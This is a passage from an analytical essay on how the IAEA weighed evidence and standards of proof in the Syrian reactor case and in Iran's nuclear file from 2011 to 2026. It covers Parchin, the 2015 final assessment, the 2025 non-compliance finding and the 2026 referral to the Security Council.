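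The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, requires more certainty for more serious charges. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, it required "fully conclusive" evidence that genocide had taken place. For the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent it, the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

The 1949 judgment in the Corfu Channel case bears more directly on Dair Alzour. Britain had accused Albania over mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters. The Court recognised that a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible for others. It therefore allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that the inferences left "no room for reasonable doubt". On that approach, Syria's clearing of the site would have made indirect evidence more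 acceptable without lowering the certainty required, so "very likely" would probably not have been enough.

A court's standard of proof may be too high for the Board, which has to act before a weapons programme succeeds and cannot itself impose sanctions. The nature of the charge also supports a lower standard here, because the Board found only that Syria had failed to declare a reactor and its design. A finding that Syria had tried to build a bomb would reasonably require stronger evidence.

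### Whether the IAEA should state a standard

Without a stated standard, Syria could not know whether it had to show that the missile explanation was plausible or that it was more likely than the reactor explanation. A standard would also help governors separate doubts about the evidence from doubts about what to do with it, since an abstention in 2011 could have meant either. Later Boards could then compare cases, which is difficult when each report uses its own mixture of "unlikely", "low probability" and "not inconsistent".

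Findlay's objection to defining non-compliance, that cases differ too much, also applies to setting a single standard of proof. A state could defeat a high standard by demolishing the building and burying the debris, and governments might use a low one to accuse rivals on weak intelligence. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement removes much of the problem with a high standard. The Board could require strong evidence before it says that a state built a reactor, and still use paragraph 19 to report a state that prevents anyone from finding out.

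An exact probability could also be falsely precise. No one has a record of hundreds of bombed buildings from which to calculate a 93% probability that a particular one was a reactor. But the chemical weapons investigators used terms with defined meanings, and the Secretariat could do the same or give a broad range.

A stated standard may not persuade governments that dislike the result. Syria and Russia rejected the chemical weapons findings, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension of the joint investigation's mandate. A standard still seems useful even when it changes no votes, because critics who argue that the evidence doesn't meet it have to say which part falls short. For Dair Alzour, a standard would have required the Secretariat to define "very likely", and the Board to say whether that was enough to find that Syria had built a reactor.

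## Iran, 2011 to 2015: documents judged "credible"

In Syria, inspectors could add their own samples to what other governments had supplied, but the most serious allegations about Iran relied heavily on documents that the Secretariat did not publish. The documents described work on a nuclear warhead, most of it before 2004. On 8 November 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave the Board the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), a report on Iran known as GOV/2011/65, with an annex setting out this evidence. The Board released the report ten days later, so anyone could read why the Secretariat trusted documents that few outsiders had seen.

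### The annex and its sources

The annex has three parts. The first is a history of the inquiry, the second explains why the Secretariat trusted its information, and the third covers twelve subjects, from the management of the alleged programme to the system for firing a warhead.

The main evidence was over a thousand pages that the IAEA had learned of from a member state in 2005 and called the "alleged studies documentation". These included letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings describing the production of a uranium compound, tests of high explosives and changes to the nose of the Shahab 3 missile to fit a new payload. More than ten member states provided other material, such as records of purchases, travel and payments. The Secretariat added satellite images, scientific papers, inspection results and interviews, including one with a leading member of the smuggling network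 that had helped Iran develop centrifuges. Iran confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations in the documents but called the documents forged.

The IAEA found the information "overall, credible" for four main reasons:

- The sources agreed on technical content, on the people and organisations involved, and on dates.
- They were, in its words, "a wide variety of independent sources".
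- The documents were so extensive and complex that forgery was "not likely", and they included the everyday correspondence a real programme would produce.
- Staff had questioned the state that supplied the main documents about its forensic tests and its underlying sources.

The annex does not define "credible". A governor could take it to mean that the allegations were probably true, or only that they were serious enough to need an answer. The second meaning fits Amano's 2011 request for clarifications from Iran, since a request for an explanation reasonably needs less evidence than a finding of fact. The Secretariat also used the word "overall" to judge the collection as a whole, so readers could not tell which parts it doubted.

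### What a reader could check

The annex's reasoning is clearest in the part on the missile payload. A table checks six possible payloads (nuclear, chemical, biological, high explosive, a satellite and a device that produces an electromagnetic pulse) against features described in the documents, such as size and multiple detonators, and rates the possibilities from "likely" to "impossible". Experts from states that had not supplied the documents took part in the analysis. They ruled out every non-nuclear payload that might be designed to explode in the air. In May 2008 Iran agreed that the information, if true, would describe a programme to develop a nuclear weapon.

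Iran and the Secretariat therefore disagreed mainly about whether the documents were genuine. A governor's technical adviser could examine the table and object to a particular rating, but could not examine the letters, learn which states had supplied them or find out what the forensic tests had shown. The state that supplied the main documents knew more about their origin than the governors asked to rely on them.

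The claim that the sources were independent was especially hard to check. As with the overlapping images in the Syrian case, the governments' agreement on names and dates would be weak evidence if they had all received the same report from one person. The annex gives the number of states but not how the information reached them.

The Secretariat had not always examined the evidence itself either. The IAEA noted that its staff could "examine directly" some of the information from member states, which suggests they knew the rest only from those states' descriptions. The agency had also been "shown" documents linking the uranium work to the missile work, a connection it could not demonstrate to Iran in 2008.

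The Secretariat's confidence varied by subject. It thought it had "a good understanding" of Iran's activities up to the end of 2003, but less information about later years. It had verified "through three separate routes" that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002. For other subjects, it wrote only that Iran "may" have done the work. A careful reader could use these differences to judge each subject separately, but the report's summary gave only the grade for the whole collection.

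### The chamber at Parchin

The most disputed subject was a building at Parchin, a large military complex near Tehran. Member states told the IAEA that in 2000 Iran had installed a large steel vessel there for hydrodynamic experiments. In such experiments, scientists set off conventional explosives around a metal that stands in for a bomb's core to see how the shock compresses it.

The IAEA reported that Iran had put up a building around the cylinder and later an earth bank beside it, and said that commercial satellite images were "consistent with this information". It was more definite about the cylinder itself, saying that independent evidence, including a publication by the foreign expert, had allowed it to "confirm" when the cylinder was built, its dimensions, and that its design could contain the detonation of up to 70 kilograms of explosives. Inspectors had visited Parchin twice in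 2005 but had not asked to see this building.

News reports identified the expert as Vyacheslav Danilenko, a former Soviet scientist who had designed chambers for making tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. He denied any involvement in a chamber at Parchin, according to Global Issues' *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim* (2011).

Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who had also worked in US nuclear intelligence, became the best-known critic of the claim. He made three main points in SIPRI's *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, published by a peace research institute in Stockholm:

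- A country developing its first bomb does not need such a chamber, because it can do the tests outdoors or in a tunnel.
- The earth bank was small, and could just as well have stopped the beam from an industrial X-ray machine.
- Iran had moved earth over about 25 hectares near the building but had hardly touched the ground on its west side, which suggested construction work rather than an attempt to remove traces of uranium.

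Kelley (2015) added an argument about weight in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin?*. The alleged vessel was about 19 metres long and 4.6 metres across, and he estimated that the steel alone weighed some 200 tonnes. This is consistent with the weight of a closed steel cylinder of that size with walls 7 to 10 centimetres thick, which would be roughly 170 to 240 tonnes. Kelley doubted that Iran could have made such an object at all, especially within months of a design that Danilenko dated to 1999 and 2000. The timing argument would be weaker if design work in Iran had started earlier, which is possible because Danilenko had been there since about 1996.

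### A description that matched a book

The IAEA counted the match with Danilenko's publication as confirmation, but Kelley thought someone had copied the publication. The argument centred on a computer drawing of the chamber that the Associated Press published in May 2012. An official from a country "severely critical" of Iran's nuclear claims said the drawing was based on the account of someone who had seen the chamber, and that giving further details would endanger that person's life, according to Global News' *Drawing of structure said to shed light on Iran’s secret nuclear work*.

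Kelley (2015), in *Cutting Through the Fog on ‘Possible Military Dimensions’ to Iran’s Nuclear Programme*, noticed that the drawing had four long fins running along the vessel, which made no sense to him because any reinforcement would go around a chamber. Danilenko's book contained a blurred photograph of a smaller chamber resting on long wooden timbers. Kelley concluded that an artist had mistaken a timber for a fin and added three more. He was also suspicious because the supposed eyewitness's dimensions matched those in the book almost to the centimetre.

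The match fits either explanation, because an honest witness would describe something like the chamber in the book if Iran had built Danilenko's design, and so would someone who had invented the chamber from the book. To tell the two apart, an analyst would need a detail that was true of the building but missing from the book, or a mistake that could only have come from the book. The fins might be such a mistake, but an artist could also have added them to a genuine account.

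Olli Heinonen, the former head of safeguards, said the drawing was "very similar" to a photograph he had recently seen, but he would not say where the photograph came from, to protect his source (Bangor Daily News, *Drawing focuses on Iran's nuke work*, 2012). Readers therefore had to rely on one source they could not examine to support another.

The arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis took a position between the two. In Arms Control Wonk's *Detonation Chamber at Parchin* (2012), he doubted the drawing, partly because the doors it showed would have been only about 1.2 metres high. But he still saw "pretty decent evidence" of some kind of detonation chamber at Parchin, mainly Danilenko's work in Iran.

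### The visit and the samples of 2015

The IAEA first asked to visit the building in February 2012. Over the following years, satellite images appeared to show Iran replacing or refurbishing the outer walls, replacing part of the roof and scraping the surrounding ground. In July 2015 Iran and the agency agreed on a "Road-map" for settling the questions in the annex. On the same day, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, an agreement with six major powers and the European Union to restrict its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief.

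Amano and his head of safeguards entered the building on 20 September 2015. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (GOV/2015/68, 2015), they found no chamber. They saw an incomplete ventilation system, "a floor with an unusual cross-section" and signs of recent refurbishment.

Ten days later, Kelley argued that Iran could not have cut up the steel vessel and the roughly 700 tonnes of reinforced concrete around it without the work being visible in satellite images. He hoped the IAEA would report whether the building had an overhead crane, how much it could lift, and how large the doors were. GOV/2015/68 includes none of this information and does not explain what was unusual about the floor. An engineer could have used such details to test whether Iran had removed a chamber, and publishing them would not have exposed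 an informant.

Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. The laboratories found no explosive compounds or ingredients that would have indicated long-term storage. They found two particles of processed natural uranium, which the IAEA considered too few to indicate that anyone had used nuclear material there.

Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2018) also criticized how the samples were collected, writing in *New Information about the Parchin Site* that Iranian technicians had taken them outside the IAEA's normal sampling procedures. The agency said it had made sure that the samples came from the right place and had kept track of them afterwards. These statements can both be true, because tracking a sample prevents someone from swapping it later but does not ensure that the technician wiped the surface most likely to carry traces.

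The IAEA concluded that its information, including the samples and satellite images, did "not support Iran's statements on the purpose of the building". It also said that Iran's work at the site had "seriously undermined" effective verification. That work could have removed traces of explosives as well as uranium particles, so the samples were weak evidence against Iran's account and equally weak evidence that no tests had taken place.

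The exchange over satellite images was more productive, because Iran could challenge a specific claim and the Secretariat looked for better evidence in response. In October 2015 Iran contested the IAEA's images by showing an aerial photograph of its own. The Secretariat then obtained new images from several sources, including a commercial one, and reported that they supported earlier signs of a large cylindrical object at the site in the summer of 2000. But GOV/2015/68 contains neither Iran's photograph nor the new images, so its readers could not judge who was right.

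From 2018, outsiders could examine published photographs from an archive that Israel had seized in Tehran. The photographs show a large vessel with a concrete block around it. Albright and colleagues listed nine features that connect the photographs with each other and with satellite images of the Parchin building, including the building's windows, vents and doors. The vessel is slightly off-centre, as in a satellite image from 2000. Albright and colleagues also described a document about a test, apparently using uranium, in the vessel on 15 February 2003.

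If the photographs are genuine, Kelley was wrong to conclude that Iran had never built the chamber. They came from a government hostile to Iran, and Heinonen, one of the four authors, had defended the IAEA's claim about the chamber since 2012, but other analysts can repeat the comparison without trusting that government or Heinonen. Albright and colleagues say that the IAEA received at least one image of the chamber early in the debate and did not publish it.

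### The final assessment

Amano sent GOV/2015/68 to the Board on 2 December 2015. In it, the IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device". These activities were "a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003, and some took place afterwards. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills and capabilities. The agency had "no credible indications" of such activities after 2009, or of any diversion of nuclear material in connection with this work.

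Its conclusions on individual subjects had changed to different degrees since 2011:

| Subject | 2011 report | 2015 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Fast detonators | Few non-nuclear uses; "a matter of concern" | Relevant to a nuclear device, but other uses are growing |
| Computer modelling | Two member states alleged it; "of particular concern" | Iran modelled a nuclear device, but the calculations were "incomplete and fragmented" |
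| Source of neutrons to start the chain reaction | Iran "may also have experimented" | One indicator was "weaker than previously considered" |
| Preparations for a nuclear test | Iran may have planned and carried out experiments that would help it prepare for a test | No new information |
| Missile payload | Forgery of the documents "not likely" | Two workshops exist and match the documents; no other new information |
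| Natural uranium at a research laboratory | 19.8 kilograms less than the 270.7 declared | Difference within the uncertainties of accounting and measurement |

The missing uranium was the easiest of these questions to settle because it concerned a quantity, but GOV/2015/68 does not give the size of the uncertainty, so readers could not repeat the calculation. The report also does not identify the neutron indicator that had weakened or explain why it had.

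In 2011 the Secretariat wrote that the information "indicates" Iran carried out relevant work. In 2015 it made the stronger claim that, in its own assessment, the work had taken place, but the report does not set a standard of proof for this. Some evidence had improved, since Iran had confirmed much of the information about its organisations and inspectors had seen two of the workshops. The IAEA also noted that some wording and measurements in Iranian scientific papers appeared in the modelling studies that member states had described. As with Danilenko's book, this could mean that the studies were genuine or that someone had used published papers to forge them.

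The phrase "no credible indications" was ambiguous in the same way as the wording of the yearly conclusions. It could mean that the Secretariat had received no reports of work after 2009, or that it had received some and rejected them.

The Secretariat could have explained more without naming its sources. It could have graded each of the twelve subjects separately and said whether governments that agreed had obtained their information independently. Some details might still have exposed a source, but a grade for each subject would have shown governors which findings the Secretariat would defend most strongly.

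### Closing the item

On 15 December 2015 the Board adopted by consensus the IAEA resolution *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015). In it, the Board "notes" the final assessment and the completion of the Road-map's activities on schedule, and further notes that "this closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board did not state whether it accepted the assessment or Iran's denials. Iran had to complete the agreed steps, but its answers did not have to satisfy the Secretariat.

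Iran and the United States drew different conclusions from the decision. The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015) quotes Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, as saying that the IAEA and the Board had admitted that Iran "has never deviated from its peaceful path". The assessment contains no such admission. The United States said the report was consistent with its view that Iran had pursued weapons-related work, and that closing the item would not prevent new investigations. The Secretariat later investigated undeclared locations in Iran.

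Several questions from the annex remained open. GOV/2015/68 does not conclude whether Iran had prepared for a nuclear test or designed a system for firing a warhead. It also does not explain where the cylinder from Parchin went or where the two uranium particles came from. Albright and colleagues wrote that inspectors had not visited a second building at Parchin that, according to the seized archive, had housed a smaller explosives chamber. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) reported in *Taleghan 2* that Israel destroyed that building in October 2024.

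## Iran, 2025 to 2026: non-compliance and referral to the Security Council

In December 2015 the Board closed its discussion of Iran's past weapons-related work, but Iran still had to declare all its uranium. In 2019 the Secretariat began asking about four places that Iran had never declared. Inspectors found particles of processed uranium at three of them. The Secretariat's questions were still mostly unresolved after five years, and in November 2024 the Board asked the Director General, Rafael Grossi, for a full assessment.

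Grossi delivered the IAEA's report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), known as GOV/2025/25, on 31 May 2025. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear plants the next day. The bombing led to a second dispute, over enriched uranium that Iran had declared but inspectors could no longer check.

### Lavisan-Shian

Iran demolished every building at Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran, between December 2003 and March 2004. The Secretariat decided there was no point in returning to take samples, so its case depends on documents, photographs and measurements made elsewhere.

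In 2019 the IAEA found indications that someone in Iran had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003, at a place it later identified as Lavisan-Shian. By 2025 it had concluded that this happened at least twice and that the purpose was to make neutron sources. Such a source sits at the centre of a bomb and, when explosives compress it, releases neutrons that start the chain reaction. The Secretariat dated two tests in scaled-down devices to 15 February and 3 July 2003.

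The first date matches the date given for a test in the Parchin chamber in a document from the archive that Israel seized in 2018. The match may add little evidence, because both dates may come from the same papers. The IAEA holds the entire archive, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) in *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*.

Iran said in 2004 that the site had held no material it needed to declare, and it did not answer the 2019 questions. Inspectors searched for the disc at a declared laboratory in 2020 and 2021. They did not find it, but could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and added it to the declared stock. In March 2022 Grossi told the Board that the matter was "no longer outstanding" at that stage. The agency had run out of ways to check, and GOV/2025/25 explains that the phrase did not mean "resolved".

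### The laboratory's missing uranium

The Secretariat traced the metal to the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, where scientists made undeclared uranium metal between 1995 and 2000. It estimated that about 10 kilograms had reached Lavisan-Shian. It based this mainly on comparing an analysis of the metal, contained in the Secretariat's documents, with the analysis Iran supplied in 2003 when it declared the experiments.

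The laboratory's accounts provided a separate test. Inspectors had struggled to measure the uranium in its waste, and in 2014 the Secretariat decided that the gap in the accounts was within the measurement error. In 2022 Iran dissolved the scrap and metal at its conversion plant in Isfahan. The material had been declared as 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium. Inspectors could then measure the uranium in solution, which is much easier than in mixed waste.

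The laboratory's uranium had an unusual feature. Nearly all of it came from one foreign supplier and contained a known trace of uranium-236, an isotope that is almost absent from natural uranium. After the scrap dissolved, the share of uranium-236 was lower than it should have been, so other uranium must have diluted it. If the other uranium contained no uranium-236, the amount that came from the laboratory is:

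m = T × g/f

Here T is all the uranium in the vessel, f is the share of uranium-236 in the laboratory's uranium and g is its share in the mixture. Suppose, for illustration, the vessel holds 300 kilograms and g is 95% of f. Then 285 kilograms came from the laboratory and 15 from somewhere else. If Iran had declared that the laboratory sent 300 kilograms, 15 kilograms of the laboratory's uranium would be unaccounted for. An error of 1% in the ratio g/f would change that 15-kilogram figure by about 3 kilograms.

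Iran replied that the vessel had already contained an unknown amount of material, which was common at the plant. That could explain the extra uranium, but not why the laboratory's scrap held less than Iran had declared in 2003. Iran submitted corrected accounts for the conversion plant in February 2024 and withdrew them that October.

The Secretariat reported that the missing amount was far larger than the measurement error. It inferred that Iran had possessed more uranium metal than the 10 kilograms that the Secretariat had linked to Lavisan-Shian. Another laboratory could check this part of the file more easily than any other, but GOV/2025/25 does not give the missing amount, the isotope shares or the margin of error, so a governor could follow the method but not repeat the calculation.

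### Marivan

The site that the IAEA calls Marivan is near Abadeh, in southern Iran. Analysts found it by matching the mountains in ground photographs to commercial satellite images, and inspectors confirmed the match when they visited in August 2020.

The Secretariat concluded that Iran had carried out explosive tests there in 2003. Four used what it called "full-scale hemispherical implosion systems", which squeeze a bomb's core from all sides. It also concluded that Iran had planned later tests with a neutron source and detectors. On 15 April 2003 Iran tested a blast shield for the detectors, identical to one from Lavisan-Shian. The agency does not know whether the planned tests took place.

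Iran began demolishing buildings in July 2019, immediately after the IAEA told it the results of samples from another site, Turquzabad. It refused a visit in January 2020 and agreed to one that August. Samples from the support area contained particles of depleted uranium. The inspectors could not enter the control bunker at the test area, and Iran demolished the bunker within months.

Iran said the bunker had protected bomb-disposal crews who were destroying old munitions. The Secretariat rejected this because crews at a large outdoor site can protect themselves by standing further away. That doubt is reasonable, but it does not disprove Iran's account. Iran suggested that the particles came from mining by another country in the 1960s and 1970s. Ore contains natural uranium, not depleted uranium, so this explanation works only if some mining equipment contained depleted uranium. In May 2023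 Grossi reported that the question of the particles was no longer outstanding either.

### Varamin and Turquzabad

The IAEA concluded that Varamin had been a small undeclared plant that processed uranium ore between 1999 and 2003. It thought the plant turned the ore into uranium oxide and might also have made uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Samples the IAEA took there in September 2020 contained particles of processed natural uranium.

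The Secretariat reported that Iran had removed the contents of the Varamin plant in 13 shipping containers and classed five of them as essential, including one that held small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. The samples could support the claim that people had handled uranium at Varamin, but not the number of containers or how Iran had sorted them.

Iran first blamed sabotage and then said the site had produced sodium sulphate, a common industrial salt. The agency found no support for this in its samples, satellite images or other information. Iran answered that failing to find the salt did not mean nobody had made it. This is a fair point, since sodium sulphate dissolves easily and 16 years had passed, but salt production would not explain the uranium.

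Turquzabad, in Tehran, was an open-air store where containers were moved in and out between 2010 and 2018. Public allegations about it appeared in September 2018. The Secretariat could not confirm them at first, so it monitored the site by satellite and did not approach Iran until January 2019, after somebody had scraped the ground. Inspectors took samples in February and found processed natural uranium. Later analysis also found enriched particles, some with up to 18% uranium-235.

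Some of the natural uranium particles had the same uranium-236 and uranium-234 ratios as the metal from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, which linked the sites. Iran suggested that scrap equipment from a declared uranium plant at Bandar Abbas had brought the particles to Turquzabad. The Secretariat visited the plant to test this explanation and found that particles at Turquzabad with a high uranium content lacked a key impurity common at the plant. The Secretariat had no explanation of its own for the enriched uranium particles.

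GOV/2025/25 mixes observations, inferences and admissions of ignorance, often within a paragraph. They divide roughly as follows:

| Location | Observed by the agency | Inferred from all its information | Could not determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Demolished buildings; no trace of the disc at the declared laboratory | Iran made and tested neutron sources with undeclared uranium metal | What became of the metal |
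| Marivan | Depleted uranium particles; demolition from July 2019 | Iran tested implosion systems and planned tests with a neutron source | Whether the planned tests took place |
| Varamin | Particles of processed natural uranium; demolition in 2004 | Iran ran a small ore-processing and conversion plant | What became of its uranium; whether Iran built a larger plant |
| Turquzabad | Natural and enriched particles; movements of containers | Iran stored material or contaminated equipment from Varamin and the laboratory | The source of the enriched particles; where the contents are now |

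In GOV/2025/25 the IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. It had "no credible indications" that such a programme still existed. The IAEA also concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It left out Marivan, presumably because it knew only of plans to use uranium there.

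The Secretariat wrote that it "assesses" some things and "concludes" others, but it did not define either word or give a probability. Readers have to work out for themselves that samples support the inference that somebody handled undeclared uranium at Varamin, while the account of the neutron sources depends mostly on documents.

### Iran's objections

Iran replied on 3 June in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), known as INFCIRC/1297. Critics later claimed that analysis software had shaped GOV/2025/25, but Iran did not argue this in its reply.

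Iran's main complaint was that the assessments of the four locations were "entirely derived from" documents and claims supplied by Israel, its enemy. GOV/2025/25 does not identify the governments that supplied information. "Entirely" is wrong for Varamin and Turquzabad, where inspectors took their own samples, and for the laboratory's accounts. It is closer to the truth for the neutron sources and the explosive tests of 2003.

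This complaint is partly about a question of fact, whether a photograph of a neutron detector is genuine, which forensic tests might settle. It is also about the standard of proof, namely how much the Secretariat may rely on a hostile government's documents when the Secretariat's own samples support only part of the story. Iran answered that the Secretariat should use only "verified, credible, and non-controversial sources", a rule under which a state could exclude any evidence by disputing it.

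Iran also argued that the allegations were more than twenty years old and that the Board had closed them in 2015. This is mostly a legal objection, and Iran had accepted in a joint statement of August 2020 that the new questions concerned material and activities covered by its safeguards agreements. An old stock of uranium is still subject to safeguards, and the Secretariat concluded that Iran had kept some material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018. Age makes evidence harder to find, including evidence that might clear a state, but Iran said that it had never had undeclared material or activities, not that it had lost its records.

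The third objection was that no Director General had ever reported a diversion of nuclear material in Iran. Iran added that the Secretariat had concluded, for 2024, that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities. Both statements are correct, but the yearly conclusion covers only declared material. The objection also assumes a standard of proof, evidence of diversion, that paragraph 19 of Iran's agreement does not require the Board to meet.

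Other disagreements were about simple facts:

- Iran blamed sabotage for the uranium at Turquzabad. When inspectors asked what the security cameras there had recorded, Iran said it had installed them only after the site became public. The Secretariat replied that photographs in Iranian media showed the cameras earlier, and Iran denied that such photographs existed.
- The Secretariat wrote that it had recently told Iran about the match between particles from Turquzabad and the laboratory's uranium, and allowed that Iran might need more time to answer. Iran said it had received no such information.
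- According to the IAEA (2025), the agency had given Iran the detailed information behind its original questions. Iran said it had not.
- Iran said that a road project explained the demolition at Lavisan-Shian, and that scrap-metal scavengers had torn down the buildings at Marivan. The Secretariat called this work "sanitization".

The Secretariat could have settled the dispute about the cameras by publishing one of the photographs with its date. The photographs were already public, so this would not have exposed a confidential source. Dated letters could have settled the two disputes about what Iran had been told. GOV/2025/25 includes neither a dated photograph nor dated letters.

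Iran had a stronger complaint about timing. It said the claims about neutron sources, cylinders of uranium hexafluoride and a structured programme were all new. The Secretariat had asked about the metal disc in 2019 and shared an assessment of Lavisan-Shian in January 2022, so Iran knew the general allegation. But if it first read the details on 31 May, it had only 12 days to use the opportunity to reassure the Board that paragraph 19 guarantees.

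### The finding of June 2025

The Board adopted its resolution, published as GOV/2025/38, on 12 June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. It found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" to cooperate fully and on time constituted non-compliance. The Board did not base this finding on the neutron sources or the explosive tests, and it mentioned the structured programme only in the preamble, where it noted the agency's conclusion "with concern".

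As with North Korea in 1993, governors could therefore vote on conduct that was easier to establish than the underlying allegations. The correspondence records the questions Iran left unanswered and its refusals in January 2020. Because the failures dated from 2019, the resolution also avoided the argument about the Board's 2015 decision.

The finding still depends partly on the disputed evidence, because the Board demanded cooperation over "undeclared nuclear material and activities". If there had never been undeclared material at these places, Iran could not have said where it went. The Board asked for "technically credible explanations" of the particles, but neither the Board nor the Secretariat defined the phrase. In practice the Secretariat decides whether an explanation is credible, and an honest state that did not know where a particle came from could fail the test. But Iran had given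 several explanations for the same particles, and the Secretariat had checked some of them and found evidence against them.

Under paragraph 19, the Board separately found that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. It also found that the matter raised questions for the Security Council, but postponed reporting to the Council. The Board made the resolution and GOV/2025/25 public the same day.

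### The enriched uranium after the strikes

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections for safety reasons and reported in September that Iran had agreed to the halt (IAEA, 2025). By the end of June, it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran.

In its June 2026 report, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began. The most sensitive part was 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and estimated the other 8, partly from past operating records. At 60% enrichment, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Iran could not use this material directly in a typical weapon design, but most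 of the enrichment work needed to reach 90% is already done.

Before the attacks, the agency routinely derived its figure for Iran's highly enriched uranium from accounts, measurements and inspections. That figure now shows only what Iran had on one day. The agency no longer has what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material is. Its standard goal is to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of such uranium within a month, and by June 2026 nearly a year had passed since the attacks.

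Inspectors could recover much of this knowledge by finding the containers, checking the seals and measuring the contents again. But after the bombing, measuring what remained could not explain a shortfall. If they found 400 kilograms, the missing 40.9 might be under rubble, dispersed by an explosion or hidden elsewhere.

Iran's centrifuges are harder to account for. Iran stopped the extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear agreement in February 2021 and had the agency's cameras removed in 2022. In a report written before the strikes, the IAEA (2025) said it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and that it would "not be possible to restore" that continuity. Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they cannot reconstruct how many it built while production was unmonitored.

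For 2025, the Secretariat could not draw a conclusion about the previously declared material that it was unable to verify, including the highly enriched uranium. The Board recorded this in its resolution of June 2026. A year earlier, the Secretariat had reported that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful activities. The change does not mean that the Secretariat found a diversion. In January 2026, the IAEA had warned Iran in writing that, without reports and access, it would not be able to conclude that no material had been diverted.

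### Who is responsible for the gap

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". It also cited its essential security interests. In September its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said the US and Israeli attacks had caused what the Board called non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

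The attacks cannot have caused the non-compliance that the Board found on 12 June 2025, because they began the next day. They did cause the first interruption of inspections, and the agency acknowledged that they had created "an unprecedented situation". The harder question is whether they also excuse what Iran did afterwards:

- On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.
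- On 9 September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections.
- On 20 November Iran declared that agreement terminated, on the day the Board adopted a resolution asking for reports on the enriched uranium. JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025) gives the vote as 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions.
- On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections once more.
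- From 1 to 3 June 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant, the only Iranian site they had been able to inspect during that reporting period.

The governments that sponsored the Board's resolutions replied in a September statement (UK government, 2026). They said the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors away from the damaged plants and could return at short notice. They also said Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

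The claim about safety is open to doubt, because a plant can be risky to visit during a war even if it has no dangerous radiation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in the same week the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

Other facts weaken Iran's argument. The agency had confirmed that the strikes of June 2025 left 13 declared plants undamaged, but as of June 2026 it had been unable to inspect ten of them during the reporting period. Iran also owed the agency a written report on the damaged plants and their uranium, which it could prepare without giving inspectors access to the tunnels. Iran may have feared that the report would help its enemies choose targets. That concern is serious, but it is a better reason for handling the report with special precautions than for failing to submit it for a year.

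Who caused the gap matters for the finding that Iran failed to cooperate, because that finding assigns blame. It matters much less for the finding under paragraph 19, because an inspector who cannot reach the uranium knows equally little about it whether an air raid or a refusal prevented access.

### From the second resolution to the Security Council

On 10 June 2026 the Board adopted GOV/2026/40 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. It repeated the finding of non-compliance and the statement that the IAEA could not verify non-diversion. It added that Iran had failed to allow checks on material it had previously declared.

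The Board's demands had also changed. In 2025 it had asked Iran to explain the particles at two locations and say where the material or contaminated equipment had gone. In 2026 it asked only for complete information on Iran's nuclear material and plants, and for access to verify that information. The earlier questions were still unresolved, but the enriched uranium had become more urgent.

The Board adopted a third resolution, GOV/2026/61, on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Niger and Russia voted against it (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Board asked Grossi to send the resolution, two earlier ones and his latest report to the Security Council and the General Assembly (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), this was the first time in 20 years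 that the Board had reported Iran to the Security Council, and it did so because Iran had failed to cooperate over the uranium traces.

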